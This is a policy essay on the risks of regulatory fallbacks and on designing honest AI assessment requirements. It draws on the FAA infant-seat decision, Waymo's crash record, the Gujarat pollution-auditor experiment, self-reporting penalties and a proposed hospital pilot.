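The long American argument over child seats on aircraft concerns a harmful fallback. Children under two may fly on an adult's lap. The American Academy of Pediatrics, in *Restraint use on aircraft* (2001), recommended requiring restraints for them, as other national policies on safe transport do. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, also wants them required.

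The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided in August 2005 not to require children under 2 to have their own plane seats, according to AviationPros' *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets*. The FAA agrees that a child is safer in a seat, but it expected the price of another ticket to lead some parents to drive instead, which is more dangerous. The acting chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board called the decision an unnecessary risk to children.

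The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) estimated that if infants had to fly in safety seats, the average family party would pay 45% more to fly. The agency assumed that a third of families would drive instead on trips under 500 miles, falling to 5% on trips of 1,000 to 1,500 miles. About 14% of all families flying with infants would switch, adding 6.4 billion miles of driving over ten years. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, the extra driving would cause 72 deaths. Seats could have prevented three infant deaths on planes in the previous 32 years, and none since 1994, so the FAA expected a rule to save at most one child every 10 to 15 years.

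The 14% is an assumption. The FAA argued that its conclusion would hold even if it had overestimated the harm several times over. If deaths rise in proportion to the number of families that switch to driving, the rule would cause as many deaths as it prevents when only about one family in 500 switches.

Newman, Johnston and Grossman, three doctors whose work appears in the University of Washington's *Proposal to require child restraint seats in airlines could cause more deaths* (2003), also expected a small net increase in deaths and injuries. But they put the break-even point at 5% to 10% of families, at least 25 times higher. Part of the gap comes from their estimate of the benefit, which was about 0.4 deaths prevented a year, or four in a decade, according to *Infants in Airplanes* (2003). The rest presumably comes from different assumptions about the driving.

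If 14% of families switched to driving, the FAA's figure, both calculations would count against the rule. If only 3% switched, the doctors' calculation would favour it, but the FAA's would still predict about 15 road deaths for each child saved. The doctors also objected to the rule's cost, regardless of whether families switched to driving. If a seat cost $200 a trip, the rule would cost $1.28 billion for each life saved.

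Other research shows that travellers do respond to burdens on flying. Airports introduced baggage screening at different times after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) used these differences to estimate that screening cut passenger numbers by about 6%, and by about 9% at the 50 busiest airports. These figures don't show how many of the missing passengers drove. The same economists' *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (2009) estimated that the public's response to the attacks caused 327 additional driving deaths a month in late 2001, and perhaps 2,300 in all. People will therefore switch to a more dangerous way of travelling in large enough numbers to raise road deaths, but their response to fear of terrorism is a poor guide to how parents would respond to the price of a ticket.

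Supporters of a seat rule can cite a travel editor who told CBS News that the NTSB had found no correlation between higher air fares and highway deaths. That is weak evidence against the FAA's estimate, which comes to about seven deaths a year. National figures could not reveal an effect that small, since nearly 43,000 people died on American roads in 2004.

The FAA is probably right that a rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if even a modest share of families drove instead, but its figure of 72 is much less certain than it looks. The NTSB (2025) again raised the benefits of child restraints in an accident report, and the FAA told CNN (2025) that it would consider the board's recommendations. For now, the FAA encourages parents to use a child seat but doesn't require one, which avoids pushing families onto the roads but leaves some infants unprotected.

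### Waymo on city streets and freeways

The self-driving car company Waymo has much better data on the fallback, which is human driving. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes over that distance. If the comparison is right, stopping the service on city streets would cause about three more injury crashes for every million miles that ordinary drivers drove instead.

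The company produced these figures, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and published its data so that others could check the figures. It also raised the human crash rate to allow for injury crashes that people never report to the police. Teoh and colleagues, who work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, instead read the reports on driverless cars and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported.

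IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers between 2021 and 2024, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but the sample there was small.

This is good support for Waymo's claim, though not wholly independent of the company. Waymo supplied the mileage, and two of the three researchers had earlier worked with Waymo researchers to write a checklist of methods for such studies. Judging which crashes people would report is also subjective.

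About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which helps explain why fewer people were hurt. Fewer injuries are a benefit, but empty cars carry no passengers, so the advantage may be smaller per passenger trip than per mile. Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could reduce or even reverse the overall benefit if they add traffic.

The average driver may not be the right comparison either, because the average includes people who drive drunk or distracted. Without Waymo, some passengers would take a bus or a taxi with a sober driver, while others would drive themselves home from a bar.

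On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The first pause followed similar incidents in May, which also led to a recall (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*), and Waymo had gradually resumed the rides from late July.

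Two more recalls followed in November, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), one concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already fixed with new software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, with 11 incidents recorded by Waymo since the start of October, none causing a collision or injury. Waymo had no permanent fix for this problem, so the cars stayed off freeways.

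Both Waymo and IIHS left freeways out of their comparisons, so the suspension doesn't contradict the 82% figure. A car can be excellent at city junctions and still misread a line of traffic cones at high speed. Freeway passengers who switch to human drivers may be safer or less safe, but the people most exposed to this fault are construction workers, who didn't choose to ride in a robotaxi.

California's decision to stop the freeway service and leave the city service running therefore looks reasonable, because the freeway service had a known fault and no comparable safety record. Sataua reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can keep learning while the service is stopped.

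People disagree about how safe the city service needs to be. The Governors Highway Safety Association complains in its statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. He also pointed out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its past record may not describe the cars now on the road. That is a good reason to keep monitoring them, but a stricter standard could also do harm if people are injured in ordinary cars while Waymo works towards it.

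### Cancelled algorithms and uncounted benefits

Supporters of strict screening see an abandoned system as a sign that screening works. They argue that an organisation should not use a system it cannot show to be safe and lawful. Several cancellations of public-sector algorithms support this view.

Britain's Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. The department suspended it in August 2020, before a legal challenge reached court. The Dutch government's SyRI system linked personal data from several agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system was too opaque to check. People flagged by either system had little chance of finding out why, so the harm could have continued for years.

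Both systems were already in use, and lawyers and campaigners played a large part in stopping them. These cases are therefore better evidence for letting outsiders examine and challenge a system than for self-assessment by organisations.

An organisation that cancels an AI system may also fall back on a flawed alternative. When the pandemic stopped school exams in 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed, partly according to each school's past results. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of those grades. After protests, the government dropped it within days and used the teachers' grades. This spared many students a grade that reflected their school more than their own work. But the share of A-level grades at A or A* rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before, and some universities had more qualified applicants than places. Dropping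 the algorithm may well have been right, but it caused problems for universities and for students in other years, whose grades became harder to compare.

Like critics of the drug lag before them, critics of strict screening worry that nobody counts the lost benefits. But lost benefits are also easy to exaggerate, because a company that has dropped a product can make almost any claim about how useful it would have been.

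The number of cancellations doesn't show whether they improved safety, because some prevent or cause much more harm than others. Suppose agencies cancel ten AI tools. Seven of them each did 10 units more harm than their fallbacks, and the other three each did 40 units less. Seven of the ten decisions were right, but together the cancellations prevented 70 units of harm and caused 120. If the seven had instead each done 10 units less harm than their fallbacks and the three 40 units more, the cancellations would have reduced harm overall, even though most of the decisions were wrong.

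Finding out which is closer to the truth requires measuring what happens after a tool is withdrawn. An agency retiring a screening tool could first remove it from half of its offices, then compare errors, delays and complaints with those in the other half. For a tool of uncertain value, this would show within months whether people were better off without it. Withdrawing a tool in stages would be wrong if a court had found it unlawful or if it was plainly dangerous.

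## How can a requirement be designed to get honest assessment?

In the choice model, an organisation assesses its AI honestly only if hiding the AI, switching to a substitute or filing empty paperwork would leave it worse off. Lawmakers can influence this by deciding who picks the assessor, how to treat organisations that admit a problem, which uses to cover and how much work to require. There is good experimental evidence on the first of these decisions, but much less on the other three.

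### Who picks and pays the assessor

An assessor has a reason to please whoever hires it. The best test of removing that incentive comes from Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor every year since 1996. The auditor measures emissions on three visits and sends the readings to the state pollution regulator. The penalties looked severe on paper. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence, and a plant that filed nothing could lose its water and electricity.

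In practice, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the readings unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably took no measurements at all.

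The researchers worked with the regulator to move about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, to a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

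Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often by a small margin. The new system cut these false readings by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

The plants also polluted less, with average pollution falling by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, gives the fall as 28%. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the fall, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to about 0.11 standard deviations.

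Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found it less than 50% above the limit. Plants seem to have responded to honest audits only where they expected the regulator to act on the results.

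The new system did not lead more plants to file audits, and about 30% in each group filed nothing. Some of these plants had closed or were not covered, but others chose to risk not filing. Independent auditors therefore address symbolic compliance more than concealment. Assigning auditors to New York's employers would do little about those who decide for themselves that the hiring law doesn't cover them.

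Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefits at $7,300. In 2015, Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state, using software that assigns auditors to plants without input from officials or auditors.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. But the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The parts probably also depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, for example, an auditor can take a higher fee and still report false readings.

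A health regulator could copy this system for triage tools by charging each hospital a fixed fee, assigning the auditor and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. But repeating an AI test is harder than taking another sample from a chimney. The second team would need the same version of the model and the same patient records, and both teams would have to agree on what counts as a dangerous error. Auditors would also need a legal right to information that suppliers now keep private.

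### Lower penalties for those who come forward

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that a regulator can offer lower penalties to offenders who report themselves without weakening deterrence. The regulator should set the penalty for reporting at, or just below, the penalty an offender who keeps quiet would face on average.

Suppose the fine for hiding a violation is 200 and the chance of detection is 0.3, so hiding costs 60 on average. An organisation that can report itself and pay 58 instead will do so. Breaking the rule costs almost as much as before, so hardly anyone has a new reason to break it. But the regulator needs fewer inspections, because it no longer has to look for the organisations that report themselves. If 40 out of 100 hospitals do so, inspecting 30% of the other 60 takes 18 inspections instead of 30.

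An organisation that reports an unassessed AI tool would usually have to assess it as well. Suppose the assessment costs 40, and an organisation caught hiding a tool must pay for it on top of a penalty of 200. If the chance of detection is 0.3, hiding the tool costs 0.3 × 240 = 72 on average, so reporting it is cheaper only if the penalty for coming forward is below 32. If the chance is 0.1, hiding costs 24 on average. That is less than the assessment alone, so the organisation would have no financial reason to come forward even if the regulator waived the penalty.

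The United States has tried this approach with pollution. Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and fix them. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that reported their own violations later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also moved enforcement resources away from these companies, which the improvement seems to have justified. But companies chose whether to take part, and those that did may have been improving anyway. Large companies were more likely than small ones to self-report, and companies reported failures to file paperwork more often than serious emissions.

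The same researchers found a limit to self-reporting. In Short and Toffel (2010), *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, companies with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises to police themselves. They concluded that self-regulation cannot replace deterrence-based enforcement. The numerical example is consistent with this, since an organisation that expects never to be caught gains nothing from a discount.

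### Confidential reports from staff

Aviation's protections cover individuals as well as companies. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles Airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

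NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes a confidential reporting system that began in 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it because NASA does not punish pilots. NASA's analysts remove names from the reports and warn whoever can fix the problem. They have received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the strict conditions for this protection. The FAA will not fine people or suspend their licences for a violation if they report it to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

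Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 8,800 a month in 2023, so aviation staff evidently trust the system. The number of reports doesn't show what share of mistakes they report, and NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Promises of immunity don't persuade everyone. In 2010, GAO's *Aviation Safety* found that worries about sanctions and the cost of equipment had kept some airlines and staff out of the FAA's own voluntary programmes, especially at smaller airlines.

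The FAA has since become more lenient in general. In 2015 it began handling many violations with counselling and training instead of penalties. A later report with the same title, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020), found that the agency had not checked whether the change improved safety. By May 2025 the FAA had completed four years of annual assessments but reported the results internally.

A similar reporting system for AI could reveal problems with uses that managers don't know about. A nurse who had used a private chatbot to rank patients, and noticed that it missed a heart attack, could report this without losing her job, and other hospitals would then hear about the danger. But confidentiality could also hurt patients. NASA destroys the original reports after processing them, and if the AI system did the same, an injured patient could not use a report to seek compensation. The system could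 reduce this problem by excluding accidents, as aviation's does, and hospitals would still have to report those openly.

### Where the line falls

A requirement that starts at a fixed threshold gives organisations a reason to stay just below it. In France, many employment duties begin at 50 employees, including setting up a works council and a health and safety committee. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many with just under 50 employees and unusually few just above.

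They estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. Because French wages do not fall enough to offset this, they put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. These figures depend on their model of how firms grow. Some firms may also have concealed their size by undercounting staff to stay under 50, rather than actually limiting their growth.

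Any threshold for AI would distort whatever it measures. A limit based on staff numbers could discourage hiring, and one based on patient numbers could lead a hospital to split one system into several. Counting related systems together, as the American chip rule does with linked data centres, would make splitting less useful.

Graded duties reduce how much an organisation can save by staying below any one threshold. Suppose a full assessment costs 40 and applies to tools that make more than 10,000 decisions a year. A hospital making 9,900 decisions could save 40 by turning away a few patients or sorting them by hand to stay below the threshold. The regulator could instead require a short test costing 5 from 1,000 decisions, a fuller one costing 15 from 5,000, and the full assessment from 20,000. The largest saving from staying just below a threshold would then be 25 instead of 40.

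The drawback of graded duties is that they give more organisations some duty and create more boundaries to argue about. There seems to be no direct evidence that they raise compliance with AI rules. They could still make silence easier to interpret if the lowest duty were a short declaration from every hospital, including those that use no AI. Failing to file one would then be a violation, and inspectors would have a specific claim to check in each declaration filed.

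### Making assessment cheaper

Reducing the burden of assessment helps only if it changes which option is best for the organisation, and case (a) of the choice model showed that a modest reduction may not be enough.

Sharing the work could cut costs by much more. If ten hospitals each assess the same triage tool at a cost of 40, they spend 400. If the supplier instead does the common part once for 30, and each hospital spends 10 on testing the tool with its own patients, the total falls to 130. That is 13 per hospital, less than the cost of 20 for hiding the tool in case (a). The local test is essential because a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another with older patients. A mistake in the supplier's part would also affect all ten hospitals. There seem to be no studies of whether shared AI assessments make organisations more likely to comply.

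Templates take even less work, but they also make it easier to complete the paperwork without doing a real assessment, as has happened with privacy assessments. Requiring test results, the number of cases behind them and a list of changes to the tool would make this harder. Nobody seems to have tested whether such requirements lead to better assessments.

Phased deadlines let organisations spread the work and wait for guidance. A sensible schedule would start with the most dangerous uses and require every organisation to register its tools immediately. Experience so far is not very encouraging, because both the American federal rules and Europe's AI Act ended up with later deadlines, and each postponement gives organisations a reason to expect another. Many federal agencies did finish more of the work later, but there is no comparison group to show whether the extra time caused this.

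In a regulatory sandbox, an organisation tries out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. This could help a developer like Woebot, which did not know what evidence the regulator would accept. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that financial technology firms in Britain's sandbox raised about 15% more capital after joining than comparable firms outside it. But raising capital does not show that a firm complies with the rules, and the regulator chose which firms to admit, which may explain some of the difference. Sandboxes also require a lot of staff time per product, so they suit new kinds of AI better than familiar ones such as hiring tools.

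Giving staff an approved chatbot is meant to reduce shadow AI, but there is still no good evidence that it does. An employer may want to provide one anyway, because any work staff move to it no longer involves sending patients' data to an outside company.

### What a public register should record

In the federal AI inventories, Homeland Security erased safeguard details when it downgraded a tool, and it retired others without naming a replacement. A better register would keep every earlier entry, require a written reason for each downgrade and record what replaced each retired tool.

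| Field | What it would help to reveal |
|---|---|
| Permanent identification number, with all earlier entries preserved | Tools that disappear or change category when an organisation renames them |
| Reason for each downgrade, including how staff use the output | Whether a reclassification is correct or mistaken |
| Reason for retirement, and what does the job now | Abstention or displacement, and the quality of the fallback |
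| Date of first use | Concealment before the tool was listed |
| Main findings, and what changed because of them | Substantive or symbolic compliance |

An organisation that moves an AI tool to a lower category should give a more specific reason than "not a principal basis". A hospital downgrading its triage tool, for example, could report how often nurses overrule the tool's ranking and how long they spend on each patient.

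An honest hospital that publishes a fault in the register's findings field will look worse than one that never checked for faults. The regulator could give the hospital a short period to repair the fault, then publish the fault and the repair together. Some security details would have to stay confidential, but if organisations could keep any embarrassing result out of the register, the public would learn very little from the findings field.

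Even a complete register depends on people making honest entries. Inspectors could compare a sample of entries with purchase records, suppliers' customer lists and network logs. This would reveal many unlisted tools, though not a chatbot that a nurse uses on their own phone.

### How to pilot a requirement

Before applying a requirement everywhere, a regulator could test it on some organisations. Suppose 200 hospitals use AI to sort emergency patients. Researchers first record which tools each hospital uses and survey staff anonymously about their use of private chatbots. They also record how long urgent patients wait and how often the hospital misses a serious case. The regulator then announces which 100 hospitals, chosen at random, must comply now and tells the other 100 that they will start in a year.

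A year later, 60 of the first 100 hospitals have published an assessment and 40 have not. Researchers then visit 20 hospitals from each of these groups, chosen at random, and promise not to pass individual results to the enforcement staff. The results might look like this:

| What the visits find | Hospitals visited | Estimate for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Published, with a proper test and any necessary changes | 14 | 42 |
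| Published, but with no real test | 6 | 18 |
| Not published, and stopped using AI | 8 | 16 |
| Not published, and moved to a tool outside the rule | 5 | 10 |
| Not published, and relabelled the same use | 3 | 6 |
| Not published, and still using the tool secretly | 4 | 8 |

Each visited hospital that published an assessment represents three hospitals, and each one that did not represents two. Counting published assessments would have put compliance at 60%, but only 42% of hospitals complied in substance. The estimate of eight secret users is rough. The true number could easily be four or twelve, and more visits would narrow that range.

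Comparing hospitals with and without the requirement shows how many stopped using AI because of it. If 16 of the 100 hospitals under the requirement stopped during the year, and five of the 100 others did too, the requirement probably accounts for about 11 of the 16. Waiting times and missed cases would show whether patients were better off, although 200 hospitals might be too few to detect a change in rare deaths.

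The pilot could also test the parts of the design separately, which the Gujarat experiment did not do. Half of the first 100 hospitals could be assigned an auditor while the rest choose their own. Within each half, the regulator could offer only some hospitals a lower penalty if they self-report. Comparing these groups would show whether either measure was worth its cost.

Each auditor would need to work in only one group. In Gujarat, auditors appeared to become more accurate at plants under the old system once engineers had checked their work at one of those plants. If this happened in the hospital pilot, the comparison group would improve too, and the reform would look less effective than it was.
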